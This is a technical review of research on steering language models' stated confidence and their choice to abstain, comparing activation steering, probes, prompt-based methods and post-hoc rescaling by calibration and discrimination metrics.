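Suppose a model gets 80% of 50 easier questions right and 40% of 50 harder ones, and states 90% confidence every time. The table compares this with two ways of changing its stated confidence without changing the answers.

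| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the easier 50, 40% on the harder 50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Stating 60% every time requires only the model's overall accuracy and doesn't help a user tell which answers to trust, whereas choosing between 80% and 40% requires information about each question. ECE is zero in both cases, so only the other two measures show the difference. AUROC for the 80% and 40% ratings is only 0.71 because they don't separate right from wrong answers that share the same rating.

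Published results often allow a check on how much a constant shift would achieve. Let B be the Brier score and g the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Subtracting s from every rating changes the Brier score to

B − 2sg + s²

This is lowest when s = g, where it equals B − g². In the example, that is 0.33 − 0.30² = 0.24. Getting a lower Brier score requires lowering some ratings more than others.

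A model's ratings can also help distinguish easier questions from harder ones without matching its accuracy on either. If the model had stated 92% on the easier questions and 88% on the harder ones, its AUROC would be 0.71. Subtracting 30 points from each rating would leave an ECE of 0.18, but replacing the ratings with the observed accuracies, 80% and 40%, would bring it to zero. Isotonic regression learns such a replacement by fitting a non-decreasing curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. It keeps the ratings in the same order, so AUROC hardly changes.

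### Steering every question by the same amount

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. None of these is a reasoning model, and in all three the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly orthogonal. The prompt asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to solve a problem, and told it not to solve the problem.

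To get a wide range of ratings, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the prompt. Ten added a note, such as an instruction to be very cautious, and one added nothing. For each question q they computed

δ_q = mean of h over versions rated above 75% − mean of h over versions rated below 25%

The steering vector v is the average of δ_q over questions with ratings in both ranges. Because each question is compared only with itself, v shouldn't reflect differences in topic or difficulty, though it may reflect the difference between a cautious instruction and a bold one.

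They scaled v to the average size of the model's activations and added α times the result to the activations while the model wrote its rating. The table shows the mean rating on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Strength α | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2% | 23.1% | 29.3% |
| −0.50 | 29.3% | 51.4% | 35.7% |
| −0.25 | 37.4% | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| 0 | 45.3% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
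| 0.25 | 55.1% | 64.7% | 82.1% |
| 0.50 | 71.4% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| 0.75 | 85.8% | 99.0% | 92.5% |

Llama's ratings rise almost linearly. Mistral's are less regular, with no change between 0 and 0.25 and then a jump of 24 points.

The vector built on MATH also changed the models' confidence ratings on other questions. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, going from the lowest α to the highest raised Llama's mean rating from 3.6% to 76.2% and Mistral's from 8.1% to 86.4%, but Qwen's only from 58.3% to 68.8%. Vectors built on the base models also changed the ratings of their instruct versions, sometimes abruptly. Changing α from −0.25 to −0.50 lowered the instruct Llama model's rating from 85.8% to 39.2%.

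Llama's mean unsteered rating on MMLU was 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in the other. A vector with α = 0 has no effect, so some other part of the set-up must have differed, and only the shifts within each experiment are comparable.

These results show that a vector can control the average rating. A researcher could use the vector to lower average confidence to match average accuracy, which would improve ECE in the same way that stating 60% on every question does in the example.

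Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, measured how steering at a single strength affects calibration. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered factual questions directly, then rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues steered only the rating step, so the answers stayed the same.

They found ten components in each model that contributed strongly to high ratings. For each component, the steering vector was its average output when the model rated its own wrong answer, minus its average output when that answer was replaced with the correct one. They used only cases where this swap sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers.

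Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. This suggests that a vector made this way does not represent correctness. In a control experiment on Qwen, swapping in the correct answer lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.50 in the model's raw scores, and swapping in a different, plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.71.

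Steering still lowered ECE substantially. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, the best steering strengths lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.111. The next table compares the lowest Brier score under steering with the score after the best constant shift in confidence, calculated as B − g². The calculation sets g equal to the unsteered ECE, which is exact if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, and ignores that confidence cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

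| Model and questions | ECE, unsteered | Brier, unsteered | Brier, constant shift | Brier, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.170 | 0.146 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.188 | 0.130 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.453 | 0.196 | 0.199 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.485 | 0.181 | 0.159 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.265 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.231 | 0.263 |

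Steering beat the constant shift in three of the six cases, and in those three the shift alone would account for 81% to 93% of the improvement. The extra gain could be real, because if an overconfident model rates nearly every answer close to the maximum, lowering the ratings may reveal differences between answers that were hidden before. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would test this directly.

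The steering strength with the best ECE may also have made the ratings less informative. When α rose from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA, ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the ratings probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Rescaling the ratings after the model has written them is simpler than steering and worked better. In four comparisons, Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to labelled examples, gave an ECE of 0.008 to 0.036. The best steering strength gave a worse ECE each time, ranging from 0.020 to 0.103. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence about how the model produces ratings, not as the most accurate way to correct them.

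### Choosing a strength for each question

A single strength can't lower confidence on hard questions and raise it on easy ones. Miao and Ungar therefore developed an adaptive method that sets α separately for each question:

1. A linear probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and estimates how often the model will solve the problem. Isotonic regression, fitted on held-out questions, corrects this estimate and gives a target confidence c*.
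2. On validation questions, they try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and record the average rating at each one. This gives a curve T(α).
3. They invert the curve to find the strength that produces the target on average, α* = T⁻¹(c*).
4. The model rates each test question 50 times while they steer it with α*, and the average is its final confidence.

In a separate run without steering, the model attempts each MATH problem 50 times, and Miao and Ungar take the share of correct solutions as its accuracy on that problem. They then compare this accuracy with the average rating.

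| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction | Brier, unsteered | Brier, constant shift at best | Brier, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 4.0 times | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% | 10.6 times | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% | 3.4 times | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as 4 to 7 times, but only Llama's ratio is in that range. The Brier scores are low partly because they seem to compare confidence with the share of 50 attempts that were correct, not with a single right or wrong answer. Under that scoring, stating 80% and 40% in the opening example would earn a perfect 0 instead of 0.20.

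The constant-shift column uses the same formula as before. Llama's Brier score improved much more than a constant shift could achieve, so its steered ratings must vary usefully between questions. Mistral's improved somewhat more than a shift could achieve, and Qwen's hardly more. Subtracting the same number from every rating might achieve nearly all of Qwen's gain.

The comparison is also unfair because the steered ratings use labelled MATH problems to train the probe, correct its estimates and choose the steering layer, while the unsteered ratings get no correction. Correction alone can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), isotonic regression on stated confidence, without any steering, reduced ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032.

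### What steering adds to the probe's estimate

The new information in the adaptive method comes from the probe, and steering is meant to make the model state the probe's estimate. Anyone who can steer the model also has access to its activations, so they could use a program to print the probe's estimate directly. Miao and Ungar don't report how well calibrated the probe's own estimates are, so their results don't show whether steering preserves, improves or worsens that calibration.

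There is a reason to expect some loss. The strength α* depends on the probe's target and the average curve, but not on how confident the model already was about that question. Suppose steering moves every rating by the same amount. If c is the model's unsteered rating for a question and c̄ is the average unsteered rating, the steered rating is

c* + (c − c̄)

The result therefore retains the original rating's deviation from the average. If the average is 65% and the probe's target is 30%, the method lowers the rating by 35 points. A rating of 85% becomes 50% instead of the target 30%. A rating of 25%, which was already slightly too low, falls to zero. Real models don't respond this evenly, but printing the probe's estimate avoids the problem.

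Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested direct probe estimates in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model wrote ten traces per question for 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. The probe read the activations after the trace, just before the answer. On TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, the probe had an ECE of 0.015 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

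On the same dataset, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.013, slightly below the probe's, but left AUROC at 0.825. The probe was better calibrated on three unfamiliar datasets, where its ECE averaged about 0.06, while isotonic regression reduced the average ECE of stated confidence only from 0.542 to 0.274. The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 on questions about lesser-known people and things, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence.

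A probe can therefore do more than correct the confidence scale, but the information it adds is mostly about which questions the model can answer correctly. Xi and colleagues also tested how well the probe separates right from wrong answers to the same question, and its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking the most common answer.

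Miao and Ungar's method can't distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem, because both the probe and the rating come before the solution. Right and wrong solutions therefore get the same confidence, which makes the AUROC within that problem 0.5.

Having the model state an estimate itself can still be useful when users see only text. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B's base model on traces in which they had replaced the confidence numbers with the probe's scores. On the three unfamiliar datasets, ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The fine-tuned model runs without a probe, steering vector or repeated ratings.

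The main limits on Miao and Ungar's calibration result are:

- The steered confidence is an average of 50 ratings. A user who asks once gets a single rating, which will be noisier and may be less well calibrated.
- They tested shifts in confidence on four datasets but calibration only on MATH. Xi and colleagues found that a probe trained on factual questions still ranked answers to mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer on the right scale.
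- The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and don't write long reasoning traces.
- Solving has to happen in a separate run. When the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in one response, stronger steering lowered its accuracy, although Miao and Ungar don't say by how much.

### Steering with prompts instead of vectors

*SteerConf* uses a similar range of cautious and bold instructions but never edits activations. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *SteerConf*, ask for an answer and a confidence under five prompts, from "very cautious" to "very confident". They combine the five replies into one score:

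confidence = μ × A × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the mean of the five ratings, σ is their standard deviation, and A is the share of replies that give the most common answer. If the ratings are 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, then μ is 73% and σ is about 20 points. If four of the five answers agree, the final confidence is 0.73 × 0.8 × 0.78, or about 46%. The final confidence is lower when the answers disagree or when the rating changes easily with the instruction.

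Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, none of which is a reasoning model, with and without a prompt to work step by step. They report AUROC as well as ECE. The table shows the step-by-step results, averaged over five datasets. The "Same prompt repeated" baseline samples five replies to one prompt and also uses the agreement between them.

| Method | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | Llama 3 ECE | Llama 3 AUROC |
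|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 25.0% | 0.564 | 12.2% | 0.565 |
| Same prompt repeated | 18.7% | 0.730 | 13.9% | 0.652 |
| SteerConf | 11.7% | 0.754 | 7.5% | 0.745 |

SteerConf raised AUROC, so it did more than lower stated confidence. For GPT-3.5, most of the gain probably comes from comparing several answers, because repeating one prompt did almost as well. The cautious and bold prompts seem to add more for Llama 3. They also improved ECE in both models, which repeating one prompt did not.

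Changing the instruction alone sometimes improves discrimination. On a counting task, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. The "very cautious" prompt spread out its ratings and raised AUROC by 29%. This supports the idea that prompting for caution can reveal differences in confidence that are hidden when ratings cluster at the maximum.

Miao and Ungar ran SteerConf on their own models and got much worse results. It reduced ECE to 24.3% for Mistral and 19.5% for Qwen, but tripled Llama's to 46.3%. Zhou and colleagues developed the method for larger models that follow instructions well, so this comparison doesn't show that vectors are generally better than prompts.

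Neither agreement nor a probe reliably detects an error that the model makes every time. If all five prompts produce the same wrong answer with 90% confidence, SteerConf also returns 90%. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer each time, every source of confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89, including the probe at 0.67.

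### Controls for a test of calibration

Five controls help to show whether steering has made stated confidence more useful or has only changed its level:

- Discrimination. Researchers should report AUROC for the steered ratings, along with ECE and the Brier score. Wang and colleagues show why in the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, which they trained with a calibration reward. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly moved its ratings among a few high values.
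- Random vectors. A large edit of any kind may disrupt an overconfident model and push its ratings towards the middle of the scale, which can improve ECE. A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens, measures this effect. Kumaran and colleagues used a related control in Gemma, where their confidence vector had no effect at the first token of the answer. For adaptive steering, researchers could also shuffle the strengths among questions, which keeps the same strengths but removes the probe's information about each question.
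- A constant-shift baseline. Steering should beat subtracting one number from every rating. It should also beat isotonic regression or Platt scaling fitted to the same labelled examples, since these cost almost nothing to run.
- Unseen tasks. Researchers should fit the vector, the probe and the strength on one kind of question and test calibration on others, preferably with a different accuracy. A correction that subtracts 30 points because the model was 30 points overconfident in training will fail if that gap changes.
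- Unchanged answers. The comparison should use the same answers before and after steering. Otherwise ECE can change because the model is right more or less often, or because it declines the questions it finds hard. SteerConf doesn't fully meet this condition, since it can select an answer from any of its five prompts.

Miao and Ungar's adaptive method meets the last condition because the model solves the problems in a separate run. Their main calibration results don't include AUROC, a random-vector or constant-shift baseline, or a test on another kind of question. The Brier scores suggest a real gain for Llama, but the evidence is weaker for Mistral and weakest for Qwen.

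### Later tests on reasoning models

Steering can also change stated confidence in larger reasoning models. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

These models often propose the same answer several times before they stop reasoning. Cheng and colleagues interrupted the trace after each proposal and inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The steering vector was the mean activation for ratings above the median minus the mean for ratings below it.

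Steering at the end of the inserted text lowered the rating by 3.3 to 5.2 points in one direction and raised it by 0.9 to 1.2 points in the other, depending on the model. The rise was probably smaller because the ratings were already near the top of the scale. Within each model, vectors built on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Asking for a rating out of 100 or for "low", "medium" or "high" produced nearly the same ranking of the proposals.

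Cheng and colleagues wanted to explain backtracking, so their main results show how far the ratings moved and how the traces changed. They don't compare the ECE or AUROC of the ratings before and after steering. The experiment shows that steering can change stated confidence in 32B reasoning models, but not that it makes that confidence more accurate.

The steering vector affects more than the wording of a rating. When Cheng and colleagues added it at the last token of an answer proposal, the probability of "Wait" or a similar word coming next fell by 48% to 71%. Rewriting the proposal in confident language changed that probability by at most 6%. Adding a second, confident sentence had a larger effect and ended the reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did.

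Calibration is harder to control in a reasoning model because a vector that raises confidence during the trace also makes the model check its work less. When Cheng and colleagues steered weakly toward confidence from the start, traces became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026, which has only 30 competition problems, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering Olmo recovered most of its average accuracy loss but shortened the traces less.

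Steering only the rating, after the model has finished reasoning and answered, would avoid changing the answer. A probe like the one Xi and colleagues used could supply the target. Even then, stated confidence may be the wrong signal to steer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models without reasoning and found that their stated confidence categories separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for confidence based on token probabilities. Cheng and colleagues' results also fit the view that stated confidence reflects commitment to an answer more than its correctness, since increasing confidence made their models settle on an answer sooner.

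## Steering the choice between answering and abstaining

A user can still decide whether to trust an answer that comes with a confidence rating, but abstention removes the answer. Researchers testing steering therefore have to count the correct answers lost as well as the wrong ones avoided. In most of the experiments below, the models choose without a reasoning trace, and several of the experiments offer abstention as one option on a multiple-choice list.

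### A multiple-choice test in four phases

The most direct test is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Dharshan Kumaran and others at Google DeepMind published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The team turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one correct and three wrong options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of which is a reasoning model. They limited three of the models to a few tokens but allowed DeepSeek 5,000, because it often didn't reply with a single number as instructed. DeepSeek may therefore have written out some reasoning before answering.

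The experiment had four phases:

1. The model chose one of the four options. The team recorded the probability of its choice and, in a separate prompt, asked for its verbal confidence.
2. A fifth option allowed the model to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have a correct answer.
3. The team steered Gemma while it answered the Phase 2 prompt.
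4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold T, which the team varied from 0% to 100%.

The main confidence measure is the Phase 1 probability after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant τ before turning them into probabilities. A τ above 1 makes overconfident probabilities less extreme without changing their order. The team then used this confidence, C, to predict abstention in Phase 2:

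Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C C + β_D D)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty or any other predictor tested. Used alone, it still left most of the variation unexplained (pseudo-R² of 0.106).

Setting the probability to one half gives the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. This was 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek. The paper reports 77% for GPT-4o, but the coefficients it prints for the statistical model that uses only confidence give 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. These values come from the models' training combined with the wording of the prompt, whereas people chose the reward thresholds described earlier.

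Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. The decision to abstain therefore depends partly on a signal that contains little information about correctness.

In Phase 4, every model abstained more as T rose, but not exactly as instructed. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which answering and abstaining were equally likely was

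T* = −97.6 + 1.80 C

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T* = C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer when told to abstain below 46%. Each 10-point rise in T made its remaining answers only about 1.1 points more accurate.

The original Phase 4 prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80%. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at T = 100%. In this phase, abstaining also meant asking an all-knowing model for help, which a model may choose more readily than giving no answer.

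### Which answers steering removes

To build the steering vector, the team scored each Phase 2 question by its margin:

m = confidence in the best real option − confidence in the abstain option

They used only questions that Gemma answered correctly. To get the steering vector, they took activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and subtracted the mean for 25 low-margin questions from the mean for 25 high-margin ones. They scaled the vector to 3% of the typical activation size, multiplied it by values between -2 and 2, and tested it on 500 other questions.

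Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The next table shows results at the two ends of the steering range, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The correct share is the reported coverage multiplied by the accuracy among answered questions, and the wrong share is the rest of the answered questions.

| Strongest steering | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
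| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Change (points) | +59.5 | −30.1 | −29.4 | +5.5 |

The vector strongly controls how often Gemma abstains, but the added abstention removes correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Randomly withholding the same number of answers from the top row would leave 18.0% correct and 15.5% wrong, and steering did better by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, because steering can also change which real option Gemma prefers.

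One reason is that a fixed vector pushes the model in roughly the same direction on every question. Under strong low-confidence steering, Gemma should still answer the questions on which its margin was largest before steering. Accuracy then rises only if large margins go with correct answers, and in Gemma they hardly do. Its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the test questions, although the paper gives 0.81 when describing the calibration.

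After steering, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59% of those right. Even an AUROC of 0.63 should allow better selection. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering only the third of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 67%. A program that withheld answers below a confidence cut-off might therefore choose better than the steered model, without editing activations.

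The models were not very selective without steering either. The next table compares Phases 1 and 2. Its last two columns show how many correct answers each model lost for every wrong answer it avoided, and how many it would have lost by abstaining at random.

| Model | Correct, Phase 1 | Correct, Phase 2 | Wrong, Phase 2 | Correct lost per error avoided | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 1.47 | 1.75 |
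| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 1.92 | 2.10 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 1.42 | 1.92 |

All four models did better than chance, but each lost about one or two correct answers for every error it avoided. The paper reports that abstention raised Gemma's accuracy on answered questions from 55.1% to 60.5%, but its own counts of correct answers and answered questions give 57.1% (41.6 / 72.8) for the second figure.

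With steering, Gemma lost 1.02 correct answers for each error it avoided, almost the same as its unsteered rate of 0.99. The vector seems to make the model apply its existing abstention policy to more questions without improving that policy.

### Confidence, or a preference for the abstain option

The DeepMind team also asked how steering changes abstention. It might alter the model's confidence, or it might alter the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They tested this with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the intermediate variables through which it passes. The first mediator was the change in the margin that they had used to build the vector:

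M₁ = change in confidence in the best real option − change in confidence in the abstain option

The second, M₂, was the change in the predicted probability of abstaining at a given confidence in the best real option. It represents a change of policy. The total effect c of steering then divides as

c = c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

where a₁ and a₂ measure how steering changes each mediator, b₁ and b₂ measure how each mediator changes abstention, and c′ is whatever effect remains. The total was −0.82, with −0.55 passing through confidence and −0.22 through policy. The paper therefore attributes 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to policy.

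The remaining effect was −0.32, or another 39% of the total, so the three percentages add up to more than 100%. The paper acknowledges that the parts of a logistic model don't have to sum to the total. As shares of their own sum, −1.09, the parts are about 50% for confidence, 20% for policy and 29% for the remainder.

A more serious problem is that M₁ includes confidence in the abstain option. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the margin fell below zero. A large effect through M₁ was therefore close to guaranteed, because anything that makes Gemma abstain more often has to lower the margin, whether or not it changes Gemma's confidence in its answers.

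Suppose a vector only made option 5, the abstain option, more attractive. In the unsteered runs, the best real option had an average probability of 0.37 and the abstain option had 0.25, which leaves 0.38 for the other three. If the vector tripled the weight of the abstain option, rescaling the total to 1 would give 0.25 for the best real option and 0.50 for abstaining. The margin would drop from 0.12 to −0.25, and the model would abstain. M₁ would show a large loss of "confidence", although the model's relative preference among the four answers hadn't changed.

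The actual vector may contain some of this preference. Confidence in the best real option averaged 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group, while confidence in the abstain option averaged 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. The abstain option accounts for 0.15 of the 0.50 difference in margin, or 30%. The team reports that steering moved the two confidences in opposite directions (r = −0.89), but the probabilities must sum to 1, so they would tend to do that under any vector. Controlling for question difficulty, which left the confidence share at about 71%, doesn't address the problem either.

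Other results make it likely that confidence plays some part. Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention even though the Phase 1 prompt had no abstain option. But Gemma's Phase 1 activations contained much more information about later abstention than either confidence measure. After the team controlled for both measures, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, while a probe for correctness added nothing (0.51). This extra signal helps determine when Gemma abstains but doesn't indicate when it is wrong, and a difference-of-means vector could easily include it.

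The team built the vector from Phase 2 activations because steering vectors are usually applied in the context that produced them. A vector built in Phase 1 would be easier to interpret, since it couldn't contain a preference for an option that Phase 1 didn't offer. Another test would apply the existing vector to the Phase 1 prompt and measure whether it raises the best answer's probability relative to the other three. A third test would compare steering with adding a constant to the raw score of option 5.

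### When the prompt itself triggers abstention

Offering an abstain option can lead a model to abstain even on questions it could otherwise answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third choice, although every puzzle in this test had a definite answer. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. In most of these tests the models wrote out their reasoning first, so the effect isn't limited to direct answers.

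When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose that word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". They conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it says. But the models may simply have used the random word to mean "undetermined", since the instruction still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" and no other label was left for the third case. One model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Removing "undetermined" from the instruction would show whether a meaningless option has the same effect.

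Ling and colleagues also returned to the puzzles on which the models had abstained and made them choose between true and false. They got 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a share α of these abstentions hid an answer the model could find, and the model guessed on the rest, then

α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66

which gives α = 0.32. About a third of the abstentions were unnecessary in this sense, and the rest look like real uncertainty. Even a third may be too high, because the follow-up prompt also urged the models to pay more attention and told them that the puzzle could be solved. The models did distinguish between kinds of puzzle, choosing "Unknown" on 85.1% of those that really had no determinable answer.

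One test compared three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B and required a single-word answer, so it measured the effect without a reasoning trace. Adding an explicit abstain option raised the log-odds of "unknown" against the two real answers by 11.7 in a version fine-tuned on instructions, 5.4 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. Supervised instruction tuning therefore appears to strengthen the option's effect. Most of the rise in log-odds came in the last 8 of 33 layers.

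The DeepMind result is not necessarily a prompt artefact, because adding "Unknown" had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four real options, the format that the DeepMind team used. Ling's models chose it at most 7.4% of the time, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. But the DeepMind prompt also urged caution and warned of questions with no correct answer. Under that prompt, DeepSeek abstained on 82% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 4%, so few that the team left Llama out of the analysis. An abstention rate therefore reflects how a model responds to the instructions as well as what it knows.

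### The commit-abstain circuit

A steering vector acts on the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all earlier layers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, instead looked for the individual parts of a model that favour answering or abstaining. They studied ten instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each of their three datasets combined answerable questions with one kind of unanswerable question: open questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions that require several facts, one of which was missing.

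The measurement comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Nguyen and colleagues divided the vocabulary into a set 𝒜 of tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know" and a set 𝒞 containing all other tokens. With z_t as the raw score of token t, the commit-abstain margin is

Δ = max z_t over 𝒞 − max z_t over 𝒜

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, meaning that its most likely opening for an answer was about 26 times as probable as its most likely opening for an abstention. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

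Because each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, the margin is approximately a sum:

Δ = κ + Σₖ vₖ

Here vₖ is the contribution of component k, and κ collects a few constant terms. The components are the attention heads and the MLP sublayers, which process each token position separately. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate that could scale its output down to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open every gate, followed by pressure to close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure form the circuit, which contains about 5% of all components in a typical model.

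Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. Commitment-promoting components tend to be in earlier layers. Similarly, the running total of the contributions builds towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model goes on to abstain. It then drops sharply when the model correctly abstains on an unanswerable question, but keeps rising for longer when the model wrongly answers one. On this account, the model fails to abstain because the shift towards abstaining comes late and is too weak.

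The timing result is easier to trust than the component labels. According to the paper's derivation, training tends to open a component's gate if the component favours answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and to close it in the opposite case. A component that pushed strongly for abstention only on unanswerable questions would therefore be labelled commitment-promoting. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, not less, with 31.7% of decisions changing from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changing the other way. Removing them also lowered the margin's AUROC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17 on average, so this group seems to contain some of the most useful information about when to abstain.

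Nguyen and colleagues also amplified each group by multiplying its output by up to 3. The table also includes decision accuracy, calculated as one minus the average of the two error rates. This calculation assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and it reproduces the figure reported for the unmodified models.

| Intervention | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions | Decision accuracy |
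|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% | 69.2% |
| Abstention components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% | 69.4% |
| Commitment components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| Classifier trained on the circuit | 12.7% | about 24.5% | 81.4% |

Amplifying the abstention components removed a third of the unsupported answers but added almost as many unnecessary abstentions. Decision accuracy stayed at about 69% with steering in either direction. As in Gemma, the intervention changed how often the models abstained but hardly improved how well they chose which questions to answer.

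Multiplying the commitment components by 10 almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even multiplying the abstention components by 1,000 left many unsupported answers. Results at 100 and 1,000 were nearly identical because the next layer rescales its input to a standard size, so once one direction dominates the activation, making it larger has little further effect.

The last row of the table comes from a small neural network that takes the contributions vₖ as input and predicts whether the question is answerable. It improved decision accuracy by 12.2 points. Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions, while unsupported answers fell by only about five points. (The 24.5% figure isn't in the paper but follows from the overall accuracy and the 12.7%.) A user more worried about unsupported answers could change the network's threshold to make it abstain more often.

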